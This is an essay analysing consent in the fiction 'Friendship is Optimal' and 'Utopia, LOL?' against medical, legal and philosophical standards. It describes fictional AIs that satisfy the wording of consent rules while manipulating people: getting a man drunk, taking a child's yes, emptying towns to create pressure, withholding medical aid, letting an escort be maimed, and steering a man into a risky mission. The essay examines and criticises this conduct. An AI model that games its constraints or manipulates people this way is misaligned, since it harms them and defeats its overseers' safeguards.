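# Consent won by a superintelligent persuader in fiction about mind uploading

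## The story, its consent rule and the ordinary conditions for consent

*Friendship is Optimal* is a science-fiction story about an artificial intelligence that persuades almost everyone on Earth to give up their bodies and live as ponies inside a computer. Its author, writing as Iceman, published it in November 2012 on FIMFiction, a site for fan fiction about the cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship is Magic*. Members of LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning and the risks of AI, helped edit the draft. According to *MLP*, a long review essay on the cartoon and its fans, readers are evenly split over whether the story depicts a utopia or a horror.

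The AI in the story must get people's agreement before uploading them, and it nearly always succeeds. It is hard to decide whether agreement won by a superintelligent persuader counts as consent. This section describes the plot, the rule that binds the AI, and what doctors, lawyers and philosophers ordinarily mean by consent.

### The plot

*Friendship is Optimal*, a fan-written page on TV Tropes, outlines the plot. The toy company Hasbro wants to profit from the cartoon's unexpected following, so it commissions an online game, Equestria Online, from Hofvarpnir Studios. Hanna, who runs the studio, is also one of the world's leading AI experts. An AI she made for an earlier game showed signs of wanting to take over the world before the studio shut it down, and she fears that a badly programmed successor, hers or anyone else's, could destroy humanity. She builds CelestAI for the pony game.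 It appears to players as the cartoon's Princess Celestia, and its only drive is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies.

CelestAI controls all the game's other characters and talks with the players. Then it invents uploading, which copies a person's mind into the computer and destroys the original body. The uploaded person wakes up as a pony in a "shard", a region of the game world that CelestAI designs around their wishes. Many of the first to upload are terminally ill. Healthy people follow, among them David, who is lonely and unsuccessful at dating, and Lars, who has made money from the game and cares about wealth and status. As people leave, essential jobs go undone and life outside gets worse, so those who remain have less reason to stay.

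Within a few decades one man is left on Earth, and he dies without agreeing to upload. CelestAI then converts the planet into computers to run the game, moves on to the rest of the Milky Way, and by the story's end is taking other galaxies apart for material. It finds one alien species that fits its programmed definition of "human" and persuades its members to upload too, but destroys other intelligent species that do not fit.

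CelestAI has some fanciful technology, including microscopic robots, but TV Tropes attributes most of its success to an inhuman knowledge of psychology and great speed of thought. That makes it a superintelligence in the sense used here, a system far better than any human at predicting and persuading people. Iceman has allowed other authors to write in the same setting, which fans call the Optimalverse. Their stories include *Always Say No* and *Caelum Est Conterrens*.

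### The consent rule

Hanna's rule is essentially that CelestAI may not upload a person, or alter an uploaded person's mind, unless that person agrees. The wording has gaps that CelestAI uses, but the idea behind the rule is sensible.

Without a consent rule, anyone who tells a powerful machine to do people good has to define "good", and a small mistake in the definition may be fatal. In the story, a depressed programmer accidentally creates an AI that is about to release an engineered plague, which would force every human face into something like a smile, when CelestAI stops it. Smiling is a fair sign of happiness in ordinary life but a terrible target for a machine that can produce smiles directly. A consent rule would have blocked that machine however it defined happiness, because hardly anyone would agree to catch the disease if the machine merely asked.

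So the rule seems to protect people without anyone having to define what is good for them. Hanna does not need to know whether life as a pony is worth having, because each person can judge that for themselves. If CelestAI has misunderstood what some people value, they can refuse. The rule also suits a programmer, since software can detect a spoken or written yes, but nobody knows how to write software that detects whether a life is good.

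Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which went online in 2002, imagines the opposite arrangement, in which an AI transforms everyone's existence to keep them from harm and asks nobody. The central character, Caroline, was 106 and dying of cancer in a nursing home when the AI restored her to youth. Nearly six centuries later she still thinks of this as "that violation". Although the benefit could hardly be larger, she counts it as a wrong because nobody asked her. A rule like Hanna's would at least have given her a say. The AI, Prime Intellect, will otherwise do almost anything a person requests, so long as nobody else is affected. In a later essay on the novel, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams traced the failure to a design with no underlying ethical system, only goals framed around what people immediately want.

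The rule has a weakness however it is worded, because it restricts what CelestAI may do without changing its goal. CelestAI can satisfy people's values more completely once they are inside the computer, so it counts every refusal as a loss, and the only remedy the rule permits is to get the person to change their answer. A clinic that pays its surgeons by the operation has the same problem on a small scale, since requiring a patient's signature protects the patient only while the surgeons are not too good at obtaining it.

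### Four conditions for valid consent

Valid consent is agreement that makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who agrees. For example, a patient's consent makes a surgeon's cut into their abdomen treatment rather than assault. People can say yes while drunk, deceived or frightened, so medicine and law have had to work out which agreements count as valid consent.

*Consent*, a short reference entry from the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, describes consent as free and informed permission for a specific action. It adds that informed consent requires AI companies to explain risks, benefits and alternatives to their users. Medical ethicists commonly divide "free and informed" into four conditions: competence, disclosure, understanding and voluntariness.

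Competence is the ability to make the decision at hand, which means understanding the facts, weighing them against what one cares about and settling on a choice. A man still groggy from an anaesthetic who signs a form without weighing the decision, just because a nurse gave it to him, is not competent. Competence also varies with the decision, so a woman with early dementia may be able to choose her lunch but not to judge the sale of her house.

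The person seeking consent is responsible for disclosure. If a surgeon recommends a knee operation without mentioning that a course of exercises might work as well, the patient agrees to the only treatment she has heard of. Nobody can disclose everything, so courts have used two standards to decide what is enough, either what a responsible doctor would normally say or what a reasonable patient would want to know. Under both standards, the doctor still chooses how to word and order the information.

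A person can misunderstand what they are agreeing to even when everything has been disclosed. Suppose a bank gives a borrower every detail of a mortgage, including the date on which the interest rate will rise. He reads all of it but still believes that the "initial rate" is permanent. Nobody pressured him, yet he has not agreed to the loan he is getting. A court would probably still hold him to it, because contract law also has to protect people who rely on signatures. Consent can therefore be legally binding without being morally valid, and a rule that requires only a signature tests only whether it is legally binding.

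A choice is voluntary when it is the person's own and nobody else has imposed it. If a warehouse manager tells a worker that she can sign away her overtime pay or lose her shifts, her consent is not voluntary, even though she is competent, has the facts and understands them.

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. A clear explanation does not help a patient who is too drugged to follow it. The conditions also leave it slightly unclear where alternatives belong. An article in the magazine Dazed on glasses that secretly film passers-by lists alternatives as a requirement of true consent, along with understanding and freedom from coercion. In the fourfold scheme, alternatives fall under both disclosure, because the person should hear about them, and voluntariness, because the person may need to have some that are worth taking. These requirements are separate, since a patient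 can know all about a treatment that no hospital within reach provides. Having alternatives worth taking will matter a good deal for the last people on an emptying Earth.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

CelestAI casts more doubt on voluntariness than on any other condition for consent. Judging voluntariness requires careful wording, so I will use variations of one example to distinguish the main kinds of influence. Ruth wants her elderly neighbour to sell her his house.

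She might show him the cost of mending the roof and point out that a flat in town would put him near his daughter. This is persuasion, which means changing someone's mind by giving reasons they can weigh. He can check the roofer's figures, and he can answer that he would miss the garden.

Ruth might instead threaten to report his unlicensed extension to the council unless he sells. This is coercion, which means getting someone's agreement by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. He may reason well and correctly choose the less bad option, which is why a coerced person can be competent, informed and clear-headed and still not have consented. Calling something a threat assumes a baseline against which to measure "worse off", and disputes about coercion are often about that baseline.

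Manipulation is the influence in between, which works by trickery, by pressure short of a threat, or by bypassing a person's reasoning. Ruth could invent a rival buyer who needs an answer by tonight. Or, without saying anything false, she could call on the anniversary of his wife's death, when the house feels emptiest, to talk about how large it is for one person.

Inventing a rival buyer undermines disclosure as well as voluntariness, and anyone who learns the facts can point to the lie. The visit on the anniversary involves no lie or threat, and everything Ruth says might appear in the honest version of the conversation. If she has done wrong, it is by choosing the day for its effect on his judgement. But honest persuaders also choose their moment, and a friend who waited for a calm evening to raise the same subject would seem considerate.

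### When one side can predict the other

The four conditions also suit parties who are not equals. A surgeon knows far more about knees than a patient does, and disclosure exists to narrow that gap. American judges set out the Nuremberg Code in 1947, after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. Among other things, the Code requires that a person's consent to an experiment be free of "over-reaching", which means taking unfair advantage of a stronger position.

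The conditions do assume a rough equality of another kind. The surgeon knows more about knees, but she has no special access to the patient's reasoning. If he hesitates, she cannot predict which sentence would persuade him, and his power to refuse depends partly on that. She tries an explanation or two, and if they do not convince him, he goes home without the operation.

Suppose this ignorance disappears, and one side can work out how the other would reply to any opening, how the talk would go from there, and which of a great many possible conversations would end in a yes. It then holds that conversation. Steven_Bukal, a LessWrong member who commented on Iceman's draft, drew the lesson from the story that people who talk with a superintelligence, even freely, will probably leave in the state of mind it wanted.

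Such a conversation appears to meet all four conditions. The person is a sober adult, and CelestAI answers every question truthfully, explains uploading until the person can explain it back, and makes no threats. But the person's consent was never in much doubt, because CelestAI would have held a different conversation if it had expected this one to fail.

If anything is wrong with the consent CelestAI obtains, predictability alone cannot explain it. Anyone who knows a coffee drinker well can predict that she will accept a coffee, and her yes is still valid. A dying patient with every reason to upload might be just as predictable, and it would be odd to say that the strength of her reasons made her consent worthless. CelestAI differs in using its predictions to select what the person will hear. The standard conditions for consent do not settle whether, or at what point, such selection undermines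 consent, because no surgeon has ever been able to do it.

The simplest faults are worth checking first. If the rule accepts a yes from someone too drunk to follow the conversation, consent fails by the ordinary standard of competence, however intelligent the persuader is. The next check is for coercion, including cases where CelestAI makes no threat but has arranged the circumstances that make refusal unattractive. After that come what the person was told, what CelestAI left out, and whether CelestAI persuaded or manipulated them. The case of Ruth's visit belongs under this last question. A yes that passes all these checks may still prove little if almost everyone the persuader asks says yes. Uploaded people may say afterwards that they are glad they agreed, but their approval needs a separate check because CelestAI can alter their minds. Identifying these faults makes it possible to ask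 how Hanna could have written a better rule.

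## Checking what the rule accepts as a yes

CelestAI obeys the exact wording of its restrictions, whatever their purpose, so the first thing to check is what that wording accepts as consent. According to TV Tropes, whose fan-written summary may simplify Iceman's text, CelestAI needs a person's consent before uploading them, but that consent does not have to be informed. The person only has to repeat the right words, so someone who misunderstands uploading, or is in no state to think about it, can still satisfy the rule.

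CelestAI takes people at their word when they agree to upload, but it checks their consent more carefully afterward. It may alter an uploaded person's mind only if they agree in speech or writing and also want the change at a fundamental level. It lets them die only if they ask to and it is convinced that death would satisfy their values. The difference may be practical, since CelestAI knows an uploaded mind completely but has to judge people outside by what they say and do. But the difference also suits CelestAI's goal of satisfying values, because uploading people serves that goal and the dead have no values left to satisfy.

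### Lars's drink

Lars, the executive who made money from the game, thinks ponies are girly and loses his temper when CelestAI calls him by a pony name. But at an upload centre he gets drunk after one virtual beer and agrees to upload. According to TV Tropes, the story hints that CelestAI injected a large amount of alcohol into his blood to make him easier to manipulate.

If Lars had walked into a hospital in that state and asked for an irreversible operation, the staff would have told him to come back when he was sober. In England and Wales, the test under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. When someone cannot, those deciding for him must consider whether and when he is likely to regain the ability. Lars would have regained it by the next morning, and his upload was not urgent.

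Courts are more tolerant of drink, since people often buy and sell things after a few glasses. As a rule, a drunk person can get out of a contract only if he was too drunk to understand it and the other side knew or should have known that. Judges are harsher on someone who supplied the drink to get the signature. CelestAI would do badly under this test because it knew how drunk Lars was and had probably got him drunk.

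It is not clear how drunk Lars was. If the alcohol only improved his mood, he may still have been competent to consent, and the complaint would be that CelestAI manipulated him. Even then, he was worse placed than an ordinary drinker, who knows what he has drunk and can allow for it, because Lars had no reason to expect a virtual beer to affect his judgement.

### Rachel

Rachel is a young girl whose mother abuses her. She runs away from home to an upload centre and becomes a pegasus filly called Almond Tart. Nobody has drugged her, and she may mean what she says. She also has a much better reason to leave than Lars does.

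A hospital would normally ask a parent to consent to a young child's treatment. English law lets a child under 16 consent for herself if she fully understands what the doctors propose. The House of Lords established this in 1985 in the Gillick case, which concerned contraception. To consent to uploading, Rachel would have to understand that it will destroy her body and that she cannot change her mind afterwards. Few doctors would conclude that a young girl understood this well enough. They could hardly leave the decision to her mother either, so they would treat any injuries and call child protection. A court could then decide where Rachel should live.

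CelestAI accepts Rachel's yes. Uploading may have been good for her, since child protection fails many children and sends some back to the parent who hurt them, while she is now permanently safe. But the consent rule was supposed to spare Hanna from trusting a machine's opinion on whether uploading is good for someone. If a child is too young to decide, someone else has to judge her interests, and the only other party to this conversation is CelestAI, which wants her to upload. Someone with no stake in the answer might have noticed that Rachel needed to get away from her mother, and that a foster home could have done that and left her body intact.

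### People close to death

Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill, but that does not make them incompetent. The looseness of the rule does no harm to a woman with weeks to live who asks questions for several days and then decides to upload. She may have thought harder about it than most patients do about surgery.

The closest legal model is assisted dying, since uploading also ends the life of the body. Oregon's law, in force since 1997, requires the patient to ask twice aloud, normally fifteen days apart, and once in writing before witnesses. Two doctors must confirm that she is terminally ill and able to decide, and she must be told about alternatives such as hospice care. These steps exist because a patient who is confused or pressured by relatives can say the same words as one who is thinking clearly, and CelestAI's rule has no step that would tell them apart.

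Defoloce's story *Always Say No* includes harder cases. It is about Greg, a former soldier who escorts people to upload centres after society has collapsed. In TV Tropes' summary, several of the people he rescues are close to death and upload to survive. He also carries a dying little girl called Lydia, who at first mistakes him for an angel. If CelestAI had asked her then, she might have thought she was agreeing to go to heaven.

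Adults can misunderstand too, because it is disputed whether people who upload "in order to survive" do survive. TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a companion page of readers' reflections, argues that everyone who uploads is dead and that the ponies are copies who do not realise it. Some writers who use the setting try to avoid this by having each neuron move across separately while the brain stays conscious. Greg sometimes accuses CelestAI of killing people by uploading them, yet he believes he saves lives by driving them to the centres.

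Patients can consent to uploading without settling the philosophy of personal identity, but they need to know that the question is open. Someone who thinks of uploading as a transfer to a better hospital has missed the most important fact about it. If the pessimists are right, a dying patient who makes this mistake loses a few weeks of life, but Rachel could lose seventy years.

### Saying yes and meaning it

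CelestAI is frank with Greg about its standard: "For my purposes, intent and consent need not be congruent." It uses "consent" to mean the act of saying yes, and "intent" to mean the decision to let the thing happen, which saying yes is supposed to express.

Saying yes and being willing usually go together, but either can occur alone. An actor who says "I do" on stage has not married anyone. A woman unconscious after a car crash may want treatment but be unable to ask for it. Doctors would treat her anyway, because the law lets them act in an emergency on the assumption that she would want to live. CelestAI's rule, read literally, would not let it upload her even if she had been on her way to the centre to be uploaded. So the rule can fail willing people as well as unwilling ones.

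Courts sometimes hold people to words they did not mean. In 1952 a Virginia farmer named Zehmer, who had been drinking, wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he and his wife would sell their farm to a man named Lucy for $50,000. Zehmer and his wife both signed it. He later said it had been a joke. Virginia's highest court made the couple sell, because Zehmer had been sober enough to understand the deal and Lucy had reasonably taken him seriously.

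CelestAI's remark resembles the court's reasoning, but that reasoning exists to protect people like Lucy, who had only Zehmer's words to rely on. If Lucy had known Zehmer was joking, he could not have enforced the sale. CelestAI predicts people well enough to know, most of the time, whether they mean what they say, so it has little claim to the same protection.

The gap matters more because CelestAI keeps asking after every refusal. A single yes is final, since uploading destroys the body. The *Fridge* page points out that someone who wants to stay human must never say yes, even in anger or frustration, because CelestAI would treat it as consent. This is a reader's inference, but it follows from the rule's wording.

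Suppose CelestAI asks a determined woman every day, and each day there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that she will snap and say "fine, yes". Her chance of refusing every request for ten years is 0.999^3,650, or less than 3%. If the daily chance of a yes is one in ten thousand, she has about a 69% chance of holding out that long. Both figures assume that every day is alike, and CelestAI would do better by choosing her worst days. Some people might still hold out, as the last man on Earth does.

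### Why the sign stops being reliable

A spoken yes is usually a good sign of consent, because people have few ways of getting one from someone who is unwilling, and most would be ashamed to use them. CelestAI counts every refusal as a loss, so it has a strong reason to find ways of getting a yes from unwilling people. It can explain uploading honestly until the person wants it, or it can inject the person with alcohol. Both satisfy the rule, so CelestAI can choose between them based on speed and the chance of success. It used alcohol on Lars, presumably because that was quicker.

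The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in 1975. He observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control, an idea now called Goodhart's law. If a clinic pays its surgeons by the operation, a signed consent form becomes weaker evidence that the patient understood it. Hanna avoided having to define happiness, but she still had to define consent. She defined it by an outward sign, which is as poor a target as a smile.

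Requiring more signs would fix some of the rule's failures. A breath test would have stopped Lars's upload, and a minimum age would have stopped Rachel's. But a man who has not slept for three days can pass a breath test, and CelestAI could coach people to recite the answers to a quiz about uploading. Extra signs help most when they are harder to fake than to meet honestly. If nobody could pass the quiz without understanding the procedure, CelestAI would have to explain it properly.

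### A machine that insists on the word "Yes"

In *Utopia, LOL?* (Strange Horizons, 2017), Jamie Wahls imagines an AI, Allocator, whose programmers were more careful. Charlie Wilcox, frozen long ago with an incurable illness, wakes in a future where Allocator cares for trillions of uploaded people. It offers him a tour of simulated worlds and tells him that he will be in no danger and can return to the room at any time. Charlie says he supposes so. Allocator replies that its safety measures prevent it from inferring consent, and asks again. It also rejects "Yeah" and begins the tour only after he says "Yes, then."

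This rule improves on CelestAI's, mainly because Charlie can come back from the tour if he regrets it. Insisting on one word achieves less, because Charlie is no surer when he says "Yes, then" than he was when he said he supposed so. He has only learned which word the machine requires. A few minutes earlier he had asked if there was a way out of the room, and Kit had pointed to the upload table. The rule also leaves a lot uncovered. Microscopic machines in the air start removing Charlie's cancer before anyone has asked him, though even a hospital certain of its cure would first ask a patient who was awake.

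Allocator is following a plan. It invites Kit to choose the first world, although it has already run a copy of her mind to learn what she will choose. She picks a game in which the players are birds, and Charlie hates it. Allocator then shows him a list with one entry highlighted, a version of Tolkien's Middle-earth, and he is delighted. It calculates that he will stay for about ten years, and he does. He grows bored among elves who never do anything and spends another year as a bird with Kit. He comes back wanting to be productive and help other people.

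Allocator has a job ready for Charlie, which is to pilot a probe and survey nearby stars. The uploaded population keeps growing and needs more matter to run on. The programmers forbade Allocator to extend its influence beyond the solar system, but a human volunteer can go. Charlie accepts at once. Allocator then warns him that he will be alone and that there is a one in five chance he will never return, and asks for his explicit consent.

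Before Charlie can consent, Kit says that Allocator probably thawed him for this mission and steered her towards the bird game so that he would want the elves and then tire of them. Allocator confirms all of this. Charlie looks at the two of them for a while and consents anyway. When he tells Kit that this is what he wants, she replies that of course he thinks so now.

Charlie's consent is far better than Lars's. He is sober and healthy, has lived in this world for eleven years, knows about both the risk and the manipulation, and means what he says. Allocator deserves some credit for telling him the truth, though it risked little by doing so if it could predict that he would agree regardless. But it had spent those eleven years arranging for him to want the mission. Speakers in a University of Oxford podcast on consent law (2026) observe that people discussing such rules tend to picture strangers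 meeting in a bar and overlook long-standing relationships. Allocator's safety measure has the same limitation, since it tests one reply at the end of a long acquaintance. A stricter definition of "yes" would not have helped Charlie, because by then he would have passed any test of sincerity.

After the probe leaves, Kit sees that the hangar is almost empty and realises she has guided other pilots before him. She asks whether Allocator will seal off her memories of this, and it says it will if she wishes. She does not really want it to, but Allocator says nothing more, and she takes its silence to mean she is about to talk herself into it. She decides she wants to give humanity the stars, and she consents, in the proper words, to forget what she has just worked out.

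## Checking for coercion: threats, offers and arranged circumstances

Hanna's restrictions forbid CelestAI to coerce anyone into uploading but, according to TV Tropes, don't stop it from arranging events so that people give in anyway. Lars objects that this amounts to the same thing. CelestAI answers that putting people in situations where their own choices make them more likely to upload isn't coercion, at least by the definition in its programming.

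That may be true of the programming, but a programmer's definition does not settle what coercion is. An army that cuts off a town's food until it surrenders has coerced the townspeople, even if no soldier ever speaks to them. But people often arrange each other's circumstances without coercing anyone. A baker who opens a shop opposite the station has put commuters in a situation where they choose to buy bread.

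Ruth, who wants her elderly neighbour's house, could do something closer to what CelestAI does. Suppose she offers everyone else in the lane a generous price, and they sell. She leaves the houses empty, so the bus company drops the stop and the shop closes. Then she visits the old man and repeats her offer. She has told no lies and made no threats, and everyone who left did so willingly. The old man can still say no, but she has made his life worse.

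### Threats, offers and baselines

Most recent work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In simplified form, his account has five conditions. One person threatens another with some consequence for refusing a demand. The threat makes refusing substantially less attractive, and the first person makes it in order to get the other to comply. The other complies, partly because of the threat. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* points out that, on this account, nobody has been coerced until they give in. If Ruth threatens to report her neighbour's unlicensed extension and he tells her to go ahead, she has only tried to coerce him.

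An offer, unlike a threat, proposes to make someone better off for agreeing. The wording alone doesn't distinguish them, since a robber can present "your money or your life" as an offer to spare you in exchange for your wallet. To tell them apart, we need a baseline against which to judge whether the person would be better off. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes this approach, which explains coercion by how the victim's situation changes, as typical since Nozick.

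Nozick's baseline was the normal and expected course of events, but "expected" can mean what is likely to happen or what ought to happen. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day, then proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with what is likely to happen, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever course the recipient would prefer, so the slave owner is making a threat. In another of his cases, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, a dealer says he will stop selling drugs to an addicted regular customer unless the customer assaults someone. Nobody has a right to a supply of drugs, but the addict would prefer the usual arrangement, so this is also a threat.

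Harry Frankfurt disagreed. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which compares the proposal with what would happen if the person making it were not involved.

In his 1987 book on coercion, Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline, on which a proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than they have a right to be, given what the proposer owes them. A warehouse manager who tells a worker to sign away her overtime pay or lose her shifts is making a threat because he already owes her the pay. It is still a threat if every warehouse in town does the same and she expected it. Wertheimer allowed that other baselines have their uses, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he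 needed the moral one to say when coercion is wrong and when it changes the victim's responsibility.

When CelestAI asks someone to upload, these accounts suggest comparing the outcome of refusing with what would have happened without CelestAI, with what CelestAI owes the person, or with what the person now expects.

### The town that empties

In *Friendship is Optimal*, Lars complains that his money is becoming worthless as essential workers leave for the game. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of readers' opinions, asks what it must have been like to stay and watch civilisation slowly collapse. CelestAI can put pressure on the people who stay without threatening them, because persuading essential workers to leave makes life outside the game harder.

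The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled chains of this kind in 1978. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, a dying woman will upload whatever the others do. A second resident will follow once one person has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on up to the last, who will leave only when the other 99 have. The dying woman's departure empties the town, even though 99 of the 100 would have stayed if everyone else had. But if the second resident waits for two departures instead of one, nobody follows the dying woman and the other 99 stay.

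CelestAI knows roughly how stubborn everyone is. It can focus on persuading the second resident, and the other 98 will follow without much argument. Each of them may give valid consent by the ordinary conditions, since the town really is getting worse and they would be better off leaving.

Whether the last residents would be better off without CelestAI depends on when we take it away. If it vanished today, the electrician would still be gone and the residents would have lost their way out, so uploading looks like an offer. If Hanna had never built it, the town would still have its electrician and the residents would seem better off, unless another AI had killed everyone first. That is a serious possibility in this story, given the smile plague that CelestAI stopped. Only CelestAI can estimate how likely that was, and it is not neutral.

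It is also unclear what CelestAI owes these people. Nobody has a right to keep an electrician from moving away. When young people leave a village for the city, those who stay are unlucky, but no one has coerced them. Ruth's lane is different because one person organised the departures. If she only wanted the houses, the old man's isolation is a side effect, but if she emptied the lane to wear him down, she used his neighbours' freedom to leave as a way to put pressure on him. CelestAI certainly foresaw the decline and had a reason to welcome it. In Defoloce's *Always Say No* it can also control power grids and water supplies, so it is more like a landlord who lets the heating fail while trying to get the last tenant out than like a rival buyer.

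On Nozick's account, CelestAI is right that emptying the town is not itself coercion. His first condition requires a threatened consequence for refusing a demand, but the town's decline would continue whatever any one resident said. Emptying it may still be wrong, and it sets up proposals that are easier to condemn.

### The man who dies without help

According to a readers' page on TV Tropes, CelestAI lets a man die rather than give him medical aid. The man, presumably the last on Earth, never agrees to upload. The page explains CelestAI's conduct as the best strategy under game theory.

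The explanation is incomplete, because treating him would have given CelestAI more years to catch him at a weak moment. Letting him die would make sense only if CelestAI thought fear of death was more likely to change his mind. Ordinarily it might also refuse treatment to discourage other people from holding out, but by then there were no other people, so his illness looks very much like a means of persuasion.

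He probably expected nothing from CelestAI after refusing it for so long. "Upload and live" is a very good offer compared with nothing, but a poor one compared with what he would have in a world with hospitals. To decide whether the offer is a threat by Wertheimer's standard, we need to know whether CelestAI owed him treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about drowning. Throwing someone overboard violates her rights, but it is less clear that refusing her an easy rescue does. If it does not, a passing sailor could demand an exorbitant payment to pull her out without threatening her.

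English law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers, while French law makes it a crime to leave someone in danger when helping would be safe. Both treat a person who created the danger more strictly. In 1983 the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a squatter who fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. Although he had started the fire by accident, having started it gave him a duty to do something about it.

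CelestAI is closer to the squatter than to the sailor. No doctors were left to treat the man because CelestAI had persuaded them all to upload. It may have been entitled to persuade them, but once it had removed his other sources of help, it could not treat his illness as none of its business. If that is right, it owed him treatment, and "upload or die" was a threat to withhold it.

The man refused, so he was not coerced and gave no consent to judge. But anyone in his position who said yes would have agreed under this threat.

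### Greg

CelestAI treats Greg, its escort in *Always Say No*, worse. The human population is about 55,000 when the story takes place, according to TV Tropes, and Greg depends on CelestAI to tell him where to find survivors and supplies. CelestAI also looks after him to some extent, and limits the damage when someone throws him out of a window.

Then CelestAI finishes building robot ponies that can replace him. It tries to have him catch a deadly strain of influenza during a rescue, but he escapes infection by luck. Later it warns him several times that a mission will kill him. He goes anyway, and loses an arm, part of a leg and the sight in one eye in an explosion that CelestAI allows to happen. As he lies bleeding, a robot in the form of Fluttershy, a pony from the cartoon, offers him a last chance to upload. He survives as a pony, and CelestAI later admits how far it went to make him upload.

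Greg's agreement to risk his life for the mission did not give CelestAI permission to use his wounds to change his mind. A soldier can knowingly accept a fatal mission, and CelestAI had told Greg that this one was fatal. But it had not told him that his injuries were its purpose. Similarly, if a surgeon warns a patient that he may bleed, her warning does not excuse her for withholding a transfusion until he agrees to a second operation.

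Greg had helped to do something similar to a woman called Red Pearl. CelestAI did not tell her that he was carrying a pistol. He shot her as soon as he entered the room. The wound was fatal but left her time to upload, and he and CelestAI then played good cop and bad cop to get her to a centre. She had been planning to kill him, so the shot may have been justified. But a police officer who shoots an attacker must still call an ambulance, whether or not the attacker signs anything.

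CelestAI also tries an outright threat on Greg, refusing to upload a child unless he uploads too, but he makes it back down. The threat is weak because CelestAI would lose a mind it wants by carrying it out. Withholding medicine does not have that drawback. A patient who recovers may go on refusing to upload for decades, so CelestAI has more to gain from leaving people sick than from refusing to upload them.

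The table shows how the choice to upload or refuse looks from each baseline, taking "without CelestAI" to mean that Hanna never built it.

| Case | Without CelestAI | What CelestAI owes the person | What the person now expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last residents of an emptying town | Refusing leaves them worse off, unless another AI would have killed them | Disputed, since neighbours may leave but CelestAI may have planned the decline | An offer, because they expect things to get worse |
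| The man who dies without help | Refusing leaves him worse off, with the same exception | A threat, if CelestAI must make up for the doctors it removed | An offer, because he expects no treatment |
| Greg after the explosion | Refusing leaves him worse off, with the same exception | A threat, because CelestAI deliberately let him be maimed | An offer, because he expects to bleed to death |

The last column always favours CelestAI because it had already lowered everyone's expectations, as a slave owner can with daily beatings. Current expectations are therefore a bad baseline for judging anyone with the power to change them. In the first column, almost any bad effect of CelestAI's existence counts against it, but the verdict reverses if some other AI would have been worse. The middle column is the most useful because it separates the three cases, though only by relying on contestable claims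 about what CelestAI owes people.

### Good offers to desperate people

A good reply on CelestAI's behalf is that desperation does not make consent invalid. A man with a burst appendix will die without an operation, so he has no acceptable alternative to the surgeon's offer, but his consent is still valid. Otherwise, people who badly need surgery could not consent to it, and a rule meant to protect them would take away their best option. The terminally ill people who upload early in the story are in the same position as the appendix patient. CelestAI did not give them cancer, and hospitals are still open. Rachel may be too young to consent, but CelestAI did not coerce her by offering a way to escape her abusive mother, because it did not cause the abuse.

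The reply fails if the surgeon poisoned the patient. The operation may be just as good for him and his reasons for agreeing just as strong, but she has no right to get his agreement by relying on a need she created. In *Coercive wage offers*, Zimmerman (1981) treated the question of who caused the lack of alternatives as central to coercion. He asked whether employers coerce workers whose only choice is a badly paid job or starvation. Nozick had said they don't, provided they act within their rights. Zimmerman objected that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, so we should be able to recognise it without first settling everyone's rights.

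Zimmerman imagined a factory owner who kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and then offers him a bad job there as an alternative to starving. This is coercion, because the owner has prevented the man from keeping the better jobs he had at home. A second factory owner on the island who makes the same offer, but had nothing to do with the kidnapping, exploits the man without coercing him. Zimmerman's test explains fairly easily what is wrong with Red Pearl's consent, since CelestAI's own agent shot her.

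Greg's case is harder because TV Tropes says only that CelestAI allowed the explosion, and someone who permits a harm does not always coerce the victim. A passer-by who fails to stop a robbery and then offers the victim a lift home has not coerced her into the car. But CelestAI had sent Greg there, could have kept him away, and let the explosion happen because it wanted him to upload. A bodyguard who lets an attacker through so that he can sell his client a more expensive contract does much the same. Permitting a harm spoils the consent that follows if whoever permitted it had a duty to prevent it, and even more clearly if they permitted it in order to get that consent.

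When someone in desperate circumstances says yes, we should check how the desperation arose. A rough test is whether CelestAI would have let the harm happen if it had nothing to gain. It protected Greg while he was useful outside, and stopped when he became more valuable as a pony. For the terminally ill, the answer is probably yes, since most of them fell ill before CelestAI could have prevented it. The emptying town falls somewhere in between. CelestAI could have persuaded fewer electricians, or sent machines to do their work.

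### Offers that can wrong people without coercing them

Someone can take unfair advantage of an emergency they did not cause. In 1903 an English court heard the case of two ships that had been drifting dangerously close together. The master of a tug had demanded "£1,000 or no rope", and those in charge of the ships had agreed. The judge set the bargain aside as unfair and awarded him £200, even though the tug had not caused the danger and the ships were far better off with its help at £1,000 than with no help.

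Philosophers disagree about whether extreme cases of this count as coercion. Joel Feinberg considered a millionaire who propositions a woman in desperate need of money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to accept that the proposition might be coercive even if the millionaire had not caused her poverty. Those who reserve the word "coercion" for threats can still say that the millionaire exploits her, since he takes advantage of her inability to refuse.

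Whether CelestAI exploits a dying patient depends on whether it could cure her body. If her disease is incurable and only a computer can save her mind, uploading is the treatment. If CelestAI could cure her body but asks her to give it up instead, it is making a very large sacrifice the condition of saving her. No court could give her body back, whereas the tug's owners could repay £800. An honest offer would at least have to include the cure as an alternative.

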